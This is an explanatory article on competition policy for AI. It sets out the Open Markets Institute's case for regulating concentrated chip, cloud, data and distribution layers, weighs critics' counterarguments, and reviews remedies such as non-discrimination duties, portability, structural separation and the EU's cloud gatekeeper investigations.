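# Regulating AI at its bottlenecks: chips, cloud, data and distribution

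## The AI supply chain and the Open Markets Institute's claim

AI products depend on a chain of goods and services, often supplied by other firms, that policy writers call the AI stack. Its layers are chips, cloud computing, data, models, and the products that reach users. A few large companies control several of these layers, so developers have little choice but to deal with them to build or sell AI. The Open Markets Institute (OMI), an antimonopoly think tank in Washington and Brussels, argues that the best way for governments to regulate AI is to break up or open the concentrated layers. Lawmakers have mostly started with rules for the models themselves. OMI supports some of those rules but considers them incomplete as long as the same few firms own the resources that others need.

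### One request, followed back through the stack

When someone types a question into a chatbot app on a phone, the question passes first through the app and the phone's operating system, usually Apple's iOS or Google's Android. The owner of the operating system decides what an app may do on the device and which assistant comes preinstalled. In 2024 Apple announced it would build OpenAI's ChatGPT into its Siri assistant, and Google had by then connected its Gemini chatbot to its search engine. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report for OMI, Von Thun and Hanley (2024) describe such links as automatic routes to paying customers.

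The app then sends the question over the internet to a model, a program trained on large amounts of data to produce answers. A foundation model is a large model that many applications use. Some app makers have their own foundation model, while others pay a model developer for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

The model runs in a data centre. The "cloud" consists of servers in very large buildings that use enormous amounts of energy (The Nation, 2025). Cloud computing means renting those servers over the internet, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell about two-thirds of it. AI developers need the servers' processing power, usually called compute, for a long stretch of calculation when they train a model and for a small amount each time somebody asks it a question. The cloud providers also sell access to models. Amazon,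 for example, offers its own models and those of other developers through a service called Bedrock.

The servers contain specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Nvidia also supplies CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, and a team that has written its code for CUDA cannot easily switch to another company's chips.

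Training data is another input, and developers collect it long before the user types anything. They gather text, images and video, much of it from the public web, and then clean, label and organize it. They add material that only they hold or that they license from publishers. The user's question may also become training data, since developers use records of conversations to improve later versions.

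A layer is a bottleneck, or chokepoint, when others cannot do without it and few firms control it. Operating systems and app stores qualify, but the chatbot apps that run on them do not, because many firms compete to make such apps. A gatekeeper is a firm that controls access between businesses and their customers, as Apple does when it sets the fees and teron which developers may sell to iPhone owners. The term also has a legal meaning under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which lets the European Commission designate a very large platform company as a gatekeeper and requires that company to follow a fixed list of duties.

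Lists of AI bottlenecks differ. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists compute, data, foundation models and distribution channels. Von Thun and Hanley list computing power, data, capital, technical expertise and "ecosystems", the families of products into which a large firm can insert its AI. Capital and expertise are not layers of the stack, and a regulator could hardly order a firm to share its engineers, but they help explain why the same companies appear in layer after layer. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain*, Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, noted in November 2023 that big technology companies own or control most of what a firm needs to dominate, from semiconductors up to the user interface.

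### What it means to regulate models

In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) were surprised that the debate over AI regulation after the release of ChatGPT had paid so little attention to market structure. Much of the legislation since then concerns models and puts duties on the developer as the maker of a product. The developer may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, disclose how it built the model and from what data, or get approval before release.

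The EU's AI Act is the most developed example, and von Thun and Hanley class it as product-safety regulation. It requires technical documentation, record-keeping, risk assessment and data controls, and developers of foundation models must provide a summary of their training data.

In the United States, no comparable federal bill had become law by early December 2026, but three were under serious discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Its July version combined independent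 audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

In that bill, size determines how much safety work a developer must do, but safety evaluations don't affect the terms of trade. A model could pass every evaluation while the company that rents out the servers charged a competing developer double. Von Thun and Hanley make the same complaint about the AI Act, which treats AI systems and models as individual products. They write that besides knowledge of how a system works, "there must also be equitable access to these systems."

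### The antimonopoly tradition and OMI's reports

OMI takes its remedies from older industries. Under American common law, and later under statutes, a business that offered its service to the whole public had to serve every customer on fair and equal terms. This duty, called common carriage, came to cover grain elevators, telegraphs and telephone companies. Railways show why it was needed. A bad freight rate can ruin a farmer who has only one line to market, and a law on train safety would not have helped him much. The US government also broke up some companies, including Standard Oil and AT&T. European regulators took a milder approach from the 1980s, making the old monopolies in transport, telecommunications and energy give new entrants fair access to their networks.

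The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, its main page on AI, presents railways, telecommunications and utilities as the models to follow. It is uncertain whether the analogy would hold in court, and von Thun and Hanley admit that common carriage remains "untested" for firms such as Google and Microsoft. Applying it would also take a great deal of administrative work. After Congress rewrote American telecommunications law in 1996, the responsible agency carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to put it into effect, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*.

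The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) brought this tradition to AI. It came out in November of that year with a list of immediate actions for governments:

- ban all discrimination by powerful gatekeeper platforms in the delivery of essential services;
- recognise cloud computing as essential infrastructure, take it out of the hands of the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility;
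- treat the data that large platforms collect while providing essential services as public in nature, with a public-interest regime to govern access;
- enforce copyright law aggressively against gatekeepers that misuse the work of authors and publishers;
- reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships through which gatekeepers try to control AI development, and block similar deals in future.

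None of the five sets a standard for how a model must behave.

In October 2024 von Thun and Hanley followed with their report, which OMI published with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They narrowed the subject to competition policy and matched each remedy to a particular threat, such as the exclusive deals that tie AI startups to one cloud provider. When the US government invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan in March 2025, the Open Markets Institute (2025) proposed an alternative plan, arguing that a fairer market would serve national security as well as the public.

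The next report, the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (May 2025), deals only with the cloud. Max von Thun and Claire Lavin treat it as one integrated system, comparable to electricity or telecommunications, and want a dedicated regulator to supervise it after the dominant providers have given up ownership. OMI cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a sign of how fragile concentrated infrastructure is. That outage began with a security company's faulty software update, so it is better evidence of the danger of many organizations relying on the same software than of three firms dominating the cloud.

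The Open Markets Institute (OMI) published several more reports on AI in the first half of 2026. *Taming the Hyperscalers*, published in February, adapted the cloud proposals to EU law. Later reports covered the market for the news and creative work that AI companies use, the danger of a speculative bubble, and AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf). OMI's AI page now also lists a project called "Breaking the Chokepoints", a plan to restructure the stack so that power and opportunity are more widely spread. The page also includes projects on particular sectors, including journalism.

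### The claim in three steps

Taken together, this work argues that many harms of AI come from who controls its inputs, that existing law applies to much of that control, and that changing a market's structure works better than policing its firms' conduct.

Barry Lynn, OMI's executive director, put the point about control most bluntly in *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, his response to a Senate plan for AI policy. He wrote that AI as people experience it today "is a function of monopoly power". The harms that concern OMI include misinformation, the decline of news, exploitation of workers, unpaid use of creative work and surveillance advertising. Some of these harms are strongly linked to ownership. For example, a publisher can hardly refuse the terms of a search engine that sends it most of its readers. The link is weaker for misinformation, since a small developer's model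 can produce false stories too. OMI's list also largely leaves out the catastrophic risks that the FRONTIER Act addresses, so Lynn's sentence is too broad if he means it to cover everything people fear from AI.

The 2023 report recommended using existing statutes first and creating new ones only where strictly necessary. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* lists the available laws: merger control, antitrust law, and statutes on privacy, copyright, labour, consumer protection and the environment. Ordinary antitrust law applies after the event, because an authority must prove that a firm broke the law before it can impose a remedy. Ex-ante rules bind a powerful firm in advance. For instance, the DMA bars a gatekeeper from ranking its own services above those of rivals, and the Commission does not first have to win an antitrust case.

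The practical difference is speed. The Commission began investigating Google in 2010 for favouring its own shopping service in search results and reached its decision in 2017, but the appeals did not end until September 2024. Existing law also misses some deals. In 2024 the Commission concluded that Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection, in which it hired the chief executive and much of the workforce, was formally a merger, but it could not investigate because the deal fell below the EU's thresholds.

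The preference for structural remedies, such as forced sales of a business, rests on experience with conduct orders, which regulators have to design and monitor and which firms can often evade. Microsoft promised the Commission that it would offer Windows users a choice of browsers but failed to do so, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Von Thun and Hanley use the case to support structural remedies. It shows that a conduct order can fail, but not that a break-up would have worked better.

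EU law also favours conduct remedies over structural ones. In an antitrust case, the Commission may impose a structural remedy only where no conduct remedy would be equally effective, or where a conduct remedy would burden the firm more. An authority that relies on existing law in Europe will therefore find it hard to put structural remedies first, and von Thun and Hanley accept that the law may need to change. OMI still supports conduct rules, such as a duty to treat all customers alike, and Lynn called for the government both to restructure the corporations and to regulate their behaviour.

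### Models as a possible bottleneck

Von Thun and Hanley expect that foundation models may become a bottleneck themselves, so OMI's position is not simply "regulate bottlenecks, not models". If a handful of models serve many more app developers, the owner of a model can favour its own apps, perhaps by withholding some technical capabilities from other developers. Their example is OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024 and offers customised versions of ChatGPT. The store might loosen Apple and Google's hold on app distribution, but it might also make OpenAI a similar gatekeeper.

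In 2024 this argument was conditional, but others have since made it without the condition. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models. They propose barring all such providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service against the startups that depend on them. The companies OMI names have shifted in the same direction. Its 2023 report singled out Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while its AI page adds Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, the last two of which became known for their models.

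The DMA applies only to listed kinds of service, and foundation models were not on the list when von Thun and Hanley wrote. They urged the Commission to add these models and to designate the dominant cloud providers, whose services the list already covered. By September 2026 the Commission had designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Reports & White Papers* page.

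OMI would also use ordinary AI regulation. Von Thun and Hanley would combine the AI Act's disclosure duties with the DMA to make developers publish the terms on which other businesses can build on their systems. They would also have regulators examine how a developer obtains its data and computing power, without waiting for the finished model. OMI has since joined a brief asking a US federal appeals court to uphold a California law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data.

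## How control of a bottleneck becomes control of AI

A company that controls a bottleneck is most dangerous to AI developers when it also competes with them. A firm that only rents out servers wants every developer as a customer, but one that also sells a chatbot may earn more if a customer's chatbot fails. It can raise that customer's price, slow its service or refuse to renew its contract. Economists call this foreclosure: shutting rivals out of an input or a route to customers. Von Thun and Hanley see the means and motive for it in nearly every layer of the AI stack. They have less evidence that firms are doing it, and they acknowledge that some practices in their 2024 report are only potential, inferred from how largely the same companies behaved in older digital markets.

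### Chips

In 2024 von Thun and Hanley estimated that Nvidia designed, and TSMC manufactured, roughly 80 to 95% of the most advanced chips. Newer figures are scarce. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90%, but that figure is for 2023.

Nvidia's CUDA software protects this position, because a competing chip has to be good enough or cheap enough to justify the work of switching. CUDA's popularity in turn raises demand for Nvidia's chips. As of 2024, the alternatives had made little progress.

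When orders exceed supply, a chipmaker can also choose which customers have to wait, and von Thun and Hanley complain that dominant chipmakers do this with little transparency. Chips were scarce and expensive, though both problems had begun to ease by 2024, and large cloud companies could outbid small developers. Von Thun and Hanley do not describe a case in which Nvidia held back chips to help an AI product of its own. But Nvidia might want to favour the companies it has invested in. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, counts 61 such AI companies, including the model developers Mistral and Cohere. TSMC, which is not on von Thun and Hanley's list of companies that make both chips and AI models, has less reason to discriminate.

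They were also too pessimistic in expecting the chips that large technology companies design for themselves to be of little help to anyone else. Anthropic has committed to using Amazon's chips, and in June 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to use Google's. These deals made both developers less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on a dominant cloud provider.

### Cloud computing

The dominant cloud providers took 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Amazon lost two percentage points over the year and Google gained two, but the group's combined share was about the same as in 2024. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* puts market shares at the end of 2025 at 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. New companies can still grow quickly. CoreWeave,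 which specialises in renting out GPUs, went from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years.

The best-documented abuses predate the AI boom and affect all kinds of cloud customers. British, French and Dutch regulators found that dominant providers charged customers egress fees to move their data out, so a developer with a large store of training data must pay to use a second provider or leave the first. Providers also gave favoured customers credits for free computing. Credits help a startup at first, but by the time they run out, it may have built its product around one provider's tools. The regulators also found restrictive contracts and technical barriers to switching.

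Most of the practices specific to AI are predictions. Amazon could promote its own models, or those of Anthropic, in which it has invested, over others in its Bedrock service. A cloud provider could also slow or cut off a developer that threatened its own AI business, although von Thun and Hanley say it is not yet clear whether this will become common. The closest precedent is from search, where Microsoft reportedly threatened in 2023 to cut off search engines that licensed its web index if they used the data to build AI chat services.

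Cloud providers can affect competition without making threats, because customers buy from the catalogue they already have. When the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to manage its digital archives, it could consider only models available through Amazon, which held an EU contract. Euronews (2025) reported the case from a study by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation. The study also found that nine of 12 AI startups hosted their models on platforms run by the dominant cloud providers.

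Partnerships tie AI developers more closely to cloud companies. In a typical deal, the cloud company supplies money, computing power and help with sales. In return, it gets a financial stake, early or exclusive use of the developer's technology, and a large customer, so part of its investment comes back as payment for computing. By 2024 Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon together had put $6 billion into Anthropic. OpenAI also had to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider.

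Von Thun and Hanley argue that such partners become unwilling to compete with each other. Their example is Microsoft's decision to retire its Cortana assistant after launching Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft would have had good reason to replace an ageing assistant anyway. Outsiders also know the terms of these deals only roughly. The 2024 report puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits at 75%, while Barnett puts it at 20%, up to a cap.

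### Data

Data has no comparable market share figure, because companies keep much of their most useful data to themselves. Text from the public web is open to anyone who can afford to prepare it. Data that a company gathers from its own users, such as how they speak or what music they like, is scarcer. Large companies can also afford to license copyrighted work or to fight over it in court. Microsoft has promised to take responsibility when customers of its Copilot products face copyright claims.

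Von Thun and Hanley worry most about a feedback loop. A popular chatbot produces records of what people ask and which answers satisfy them. Its developer uses these records to improve the model, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The better model attracts more users, who produce more records. Von Thun and Hanley predict that this loop will make it "exceptionally difficult" for newcomers to challenge dominant firms.

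So far the loop seems to have helped a newcomer at the expense of established companies. OpenAI's ChatGPT held about 75% of the US chatbot market in December 2025, according to figures Barnett cites from the web analytics firm StatCounter. Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4% and Google's Gemini almost 6%, even though both companies had vast amounts of user data before ChatGPT existed. The loop may still make it hard for the next startup to catch OpenAI.

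### Distribution and AI agents

A few companies own the products through which most people might come across an AI service. Google has Search, Android and the Chrome browser, Microsoft has Windows and Office, Apple has the iPhone, and Meta has WhatsApp and Instagram. A US judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised search. Office software is closer to a duopoly, with Microsoft at 48% of the market and Google at 46% in a 2022 survey.

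A platform owner can put its assistant in front of users by default and let it read their documents and messages. It can also withhold the software functions a competing assistant needs. Von Thun and Hanley document the first practice at length, including Copilot in Office and Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, but present the second as a possibility. App store commissions are well established, and AI apps pay them too. The low shares of Copilot and Gemini in 2025 suggest that default placement alone does not win the chatbot market, though measures of chatbot use may miss people who use AI inside Word or a search page.

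The Open Markets Institute (OMI) expects AI agents to make these channels more powerful. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, warns that agents could concentrate both market and political power. Colville (2026) explains the argument on OMI's behalf in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers. Each company hopes that people will shop, book holidays, read news and deal with government offices through one assistant instead of dozens of apps and websites.

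A company that ran such an assistant could charge shops a commission on every sale, recommend the companies that paid most, or use what it knew about a customer to set a personal price. It would also select much of the political news its users saw. Colville thinks Google, Microsoft and Meta have an advantage because an agent is more useful when it can reach a person's email, calendar and files. He maps 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around their assistants. Many of these products steer users towards the company's own services or share data with its assistant. He accepts that the dangers shrink if people can easily switch agents.

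The market does not yet look much like the one OMI fears. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had over 84% of the global AI agent sector in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, which reports on an opinion by the French competition authority. The market is concentrated, but two of the three companies own no major operating system, search engine or office suite. The authority's own summary, *AI agents* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), says it is too early to predict how the sector will develop.

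*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* distinguishes two risks by how soon they could arrive. The more immediate one is that owners of operating systems and other platforms hold back independent agents to protect their own, and the more distant one is that agents become gatekeepers themselves. Colville's product map is evidence for the first risk, while the commissions and personal prices are examples of the second. Agents could also weaken the companies OMI worries about. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper critical of the DMA's focus on Big Tech, argues that AI applications may completely change how people reach online services, though it grants that concerns about the incumbents remain important.

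### The case for the partnerships

Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks regulators are trying to punish offences that nobody has committed. He begins with an old objection to the idea that a monopoly in one market easily spreads to the next. Suppose only one company makes shoemaking machines, and it forces its customers to buy its leather too. Shoemakers care about their total cost, so if the company overcharges for leather, it must charge less for machines or lose sales. It could already have taken its full monopoly profit on the machines alone. On this view, firms usually combine products for reasons such as better quality or lower costs.

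Barnett accepts an important exception. In the 1990s Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and used restrictive contracts to keep Netscape, a competing browser, out of the main distribution channels. Such conduct can harm competition even if users get a free browser, because a newcomer may have to enter two markets at once. Barnett would therefore judge AI partnerships by whether they exclude developers or cloud providers at least as efficient as the partners.

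Barnett examines the terms of the deals, mainly those between Microsoft and OpenAI, and investment records from the database Crunchbase for July 2019 to December 2025. He finds that most partnerships are not exclusive. OpenAI licensed its chatbot to Apple, and Microsoft backed other model developers, including Mistral and Inflection. Large technology companies put most of their AI investments into applications and tools, where many firms compete. Alphabet, Google's parent, invested in 136 AI companies but only two developers of foundation models. Barnett concludes that the partnerships are a sensible division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and machines and developers supply ideas.

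Barnett's investment counts are less reliable than they look. He writes that Microsoft invested in about 96 AI companies, but his table gives 25. His total of 648 companies also adds up each investor's list, so a startup with five large backers is counted five times. More importantly, the number of investments is weak evidence of how a cloud provider treats a particular developer. The contract terms are better evidence, but they come largely from one partnership, and Barnett calls his analysis tentative.

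His argument about financing is harder to answer. Training a foundation model is so expensive and risky that venture capital funds might not have paid for it. If regulators had blocked Microsoft's investment, OpenAI might have entered the market much later or not at all, leaving the market to companies that could fund models from their own profits. Critics of a partnership should therefore show how else the developer could have raised the money. Von Thun and Hanley agree that an independent startup could hardly survive without a sponsor or very large capital reserves. They attribute this to the concentration of computing power, and argue that governments should correct that concentration directly.

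Their 2024 report had already noted that Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not appear to be exclusive, but Amazon's engineers and cloud customers still received better access to Anthropic's models than others did. Early access gives a company a lead over its competitors even if they can buy the same model later. Barnett replies that competitors can strike similar deals, as Oracle did when it arranged to offer Google's Gemini models to its cloud customers. Such deals work for a company that has a cloud business or an office suite to combine with a model, but they do little for a startup that has neither. His examples are therefore better evidence of competition among a few large groups than of an open market.

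The OECD measures what buyers can get rather than debating contracts. It uses data from the testing company Artificial Analysis to combine common benchmarks into a score for each language model, then compares the score with the price of using the model through an API. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best performance at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically keeps its place in that group for only a few months. This turnover suggests that user data does not give leaders a decisive advantage.

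These figures count models on sale rather than customers, so a market with 47 sellers could still have most customers using just three. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, though it notes that data on market shares is hard to obtain. Cheaper models may also not make AI cheaper to use, because agents use many more tokens (the small pieces of text that developers charge for) per task.

The brief agrees more with OMI about the upstream layers of chips, cloud computing and data, where it considers the risks "real, persistent and expected to intensify". The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026, which few newcomers could match. OMI and its critics are thus partly describing different layers. Developers compete hard to make models, but most of them rent computing power from the same few suppliers.

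### The labs' dependence, two years on

OpenAI came to compete with Microsoft despite having relied on its money and servers. Von Thun and Hanley had wrongly predicted in 2024 that this reliance would leave OpenAI with "little, if any, incentive to compete aggressively with Microsoft". In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept only a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing work, which it gave up that October. During the same year OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave, made a deal with Google's cloud business and joined SoftBank in Stargate, a planned $500 billion data centre programme. It also reportedly began selling ChatGPT to businesses at a discount that took customers from Microsoft.

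Anthropic had two large backers in 2024, Google and Amazon, so each had less influence over it. It still relies on a backer for both money and computing capacity. According to Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, Amazon has agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic and has committed more than $100 billion of computing capacity over a decade. Amazon has a cloud agreement of similar size with OpenAI.

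The 2024 forecast was therefore right about the need for scarce computing power, but it overestimated how tightly a single sponsor could control a successful lab. OpenAI and Anthropic can now bargain with several suppliers, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google are still prominent among them. OpenAI has also begun to sell computing itself, and TechInsights lists it among the fastest-growing second-tier cloud providers. Smaller developers lack this bargaining power, and the leading labs could lose it if investors stopped funding their expansion. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a financial crash like those in railway history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

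OMI now counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the dominant companies, two years after it described them as dependent on their sponsors. Both descriptions can be true, because a lab can rent its servers from Amazon while thousands of app developers rent its models. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude and also sells Claude Code, a programming tool that competes with products built on Claude. Ramzanali and Wheeler warn that such a supplier can cut off its competitors at will.

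## The proposed remedies and what authorities have done

OMI and its allies propose four main remedies for a supplier that competes with its own customers. A regulator could require the supplier to serve everyone on equal terms, make it easier for customers to leave, force the supplier to sell one of the competing businesses, or supervise it permanently as a utility. Parts of the first two are already law in the EU. By early December 2026, no authority had made Amazon, Microsoft or Google give up its cloud business.

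### A price squeeze in numbers

The remedies have to deal with situations like this invented one. A company owns a cloud and rents computing power to a firm that makes a rival AI model. The owner spends $35 to supply each unit and charges the rival $60. The rival sells the finished service for $70. Leaving all other costs aside, the owner earns $25 a unit and the rival earns $10. The owner then launches its own model at $55. The rival cannot match that price, because it pays $60 for computing alone.

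But the owner now earns only $20 a unit, $5 less than it earned by supplying the rival, so it would have to sell 25% more units to make the same profit. If it can't, the squeeze is profitable only if the rival leaves and prices then recover. At $70 the owner would earn $35 a unit, so each unit sold at that price would make up for two sold at $55. If a new model maker enters as soon as the price goes up, the owner never makes up its losses, and customers have enjoyed cheap AI in the meantime.

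The numbers support an even stronger version of the critics' point about incentives. The owner could raise its charge from $60 to almost $70 and collect nearly the whole $35 without making a model. A squeeze makes more sense when something prevents the owner from raising its charge, such as a long contract at a fixed price, or when the rival threatens the cloud business itself, as OpenAI may now threaten Microsoft's by selling computing.

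### Equal terms

A non-discrimination duty would require the owner of a bottleneck to treat rivals as it treats its own AI division. Article 102 of the EU treaty already imposes a version of this duty by barring a dominant firm from "applying dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions". In the United States, von Thun and Hanley would use the Sherman Act, which requires proof of monopoly power, and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 doesn't require that proof, but only the Federal Trade Commission can sue under it.

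In the example, an equal charge of $60 changes nothing by itself. The cloud division bills the AI division $60 and records a profit of $25. The AI division sells at $55 and records a loss of $5, so the company still makes $20. The charge matters only if the owner's retail price must also cover it. The owner then could not sell below $60 and the rival could match that price, but customers would lose the $55 offer.

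Courts disagree about whether existing law contains the extra rule. In a 2011 case about the Swedish telephone company TeliaSonera, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm can break the law by squeezing a rival's margin in this way. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim in *linkLine* in 2009 because the supplier had no antitrust duty to deal with the rival. An American regulator would therefore probably need a new statute.

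Price is also the easiest term to check. An owner could charge everyone $60 and still give its own engineers the newest chips first, or put a rival's work at the back of the queue. Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposal for model providers also covers such treatment, which makes it a form of net neutrality for AI. Net neutrality requires internet providers to carry all lawful traffic alike. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted such a rule in 2015.

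The agency repealed that rule in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. A duty that depends on how an agency reads an old statute can disappear with a change of government, so the AI version would be more secure in a law of its own. It would also need more exceptions, since a model provider may have good reason to refuse a dangerous customer.

### Leaving a provider

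Portability means that customers can take their data elsewhere in a usable form, and interoperability means that different companies' systems work together. Suppose a second cloud in the example offers computing at $45 a unit. The rival could move there, match the $55 price and earn $10 a unit. But if fees and the work of rewriting its software add $12 a unit, its cost rises to $57 and the squeeze still leaves it losing $2 a unit. Portability rules aim to reduce that $12, but they are of little use when the second cloud has no spare chips.

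The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets cloud customers leave on no more than two months' notice. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge switching fees, including egress fees. They may still pass on the cost of moving data when a developer uses two clouds at once. Customers must also still do much of the work of rewriting software built around one provider's tools.

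OMI's 2023 proposal to treat platform data as public goes much further than portability, which lets people move their own records. It concerns a platform's whole pool of data, such as what millions of people search for and which results they choose. Access to that pool would help a newcomer far more than a few users' exported files. It would also give more parties access to sensitive information, which is awkward for OMI because it campaigns against surveillance advertising. Much would depend on who decides which uses are in the public interest, and on whether anyone can remove personal details without making the data useless.

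Regulators have tried a narrower version with Google. The DMA requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this, including whether chatbot providers qualify to receive the data. In a parallel proceeding on Android, the Commission wants other companies' assistants to have the same access to a phone's functions as Google's Gemini.

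An American judge took a similar approach in September 2025, in the case over Google's search monopoly. He ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with competitors and restricted its exclusive contracts, including those for Gemini, but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser.

### Breaking up the stack

Von Thun and Hanley describe three possible separations: cloud computing from large technology companies' other businesses, foundation models from operating systems, and chips from cloud services. They would also bar the separated businesses from recombining.

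Separation is a remedy for discrimination more than for high prices, because it removes the motive for the squeeze. In the example, an independent cloud company earns $25 a unit whichever model its customers sell, so it has no reason to favour one of them. It could still overcharge them all, and the $55 price would probably disappear, because only a company that could supply itself at $35 could offer it.

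The case for separation is clearest for cloud services, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent servers to developers whose models compete with their own. Separation is also proposed for operating systems, because a company that owns both a model and the system it runs on can integrate them more smoothly than anyone else and reserve some features for itself. But many users want that integration. An interoperability duty like the one for Android might open those features to others without taking them away from Google's customers.

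Separating chips from cloud services is meant to stop companies from tuning their chips to their own cloud and AI products, but it could easily backfire and might benefit Nvidia most. Amazon and Google do the most tuning of this kind, and their chips are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's. An independent chip business could sell to every cloud, but it would lose the parent company whose guaranteed orders made the chips worth designing.

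A break-up would also disrupt customers. Cloud and AI teams share data centres, networks, staff and contracts, and someone would have to divide these while hospitals and banks kept using the service. Von Thun and Hanley acknowledge that an American monopolisation case can take five years or more. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect only in 1984. OpenAI went from Microsoft's dependent partner to its competitor in two years, so a court could end up dividing AI companies to solve a problem that had since changed.

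Functional separation is a milder alternative in which the owner keeps the business but gives it separate management and accounts. BT, the former British telephone monopoly, did this in 2006 when it put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to serve BT's competitors on the same terms as BT. Functional separation is quicker and less disruptive than a sale, but the same shareholders still profit from both businesses, so the regulator has to keep watching for favouritism.

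### The cloud as a utility

The Open Markets Institute's 2025 cloud report combines these remedies. After the dominant providers sold their cloud businesses, the regulator would audit the new companies regularly, run stress tests, require environmental reports, and enforce interoperability and access for everyone on fair terms. Besides protecting AI developers, the sale is meant to stop a company from using another product, such as an operating system, to tie customers to its cloud.

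A utility regulator could also judge whether $60 is a fair charge for something that costs $35, which none of the other remedies does directly. Regulators have long set such prices for electricity, but power lines last for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If the regulator set the price too low, companies would build fewer data centres, and if it set the price too high, the rule would achieve little. Stress tests are easier to defend because they address the danger of outages whoever owns the servers, and a government could introduce them without a break-up.

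The report's third recommendation, on public money, also needs no court case. Governments would move some of their cloud contracts away from the three dominant providers and pay for "public compute" to hold sensitive public data and to serve researchers, non-profits and startups that the market neglects. OMI does not want the state to become the main provider. Sitaraman and Narechania drew on the same American law of utilities and networks in 2023 and also included publicly run services among their tools, alongside separation and equal access.

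The EU has so far put more weight on building capacity. In April 2025 the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. In the Open Markets Institute's European brief of February 2026, von Thun and Colville warn that support for local providers will fail without a strategy to weaken the dominant ones. Starting with existing laws, they want the Commission to speed up its cloud cases under the DMA, open another on Google's cloud, and amend the DMA where its duties do not fit cloud services. Providers would have to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a central EU body would oversee them, and companies harmed by the providers would find it easier to sue. Their eventual goal is ownership or functional separation.

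### The cloud investigations

The Commission has taken up part of that programme. In November 2025 it opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure should count as gatekeepers under the DMA, and a third into whether the DMA's duties work for cloud computing. Neither service meets the law's usual numerical tests, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU, a figure designed for consumer platforms. The Commission may still designate a service on other grounds, and in June 2026 it told both companies that it was inclined to do so.

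Its reasons are close to OMI's. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), both companies have entrenched customers who find it costly to switch, and their AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The companies also appear to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. This is the strongest official support so far for the claim that control of the cloud and control of AI reinforce each other, though the finding is preliminary and the companies could reply to it.

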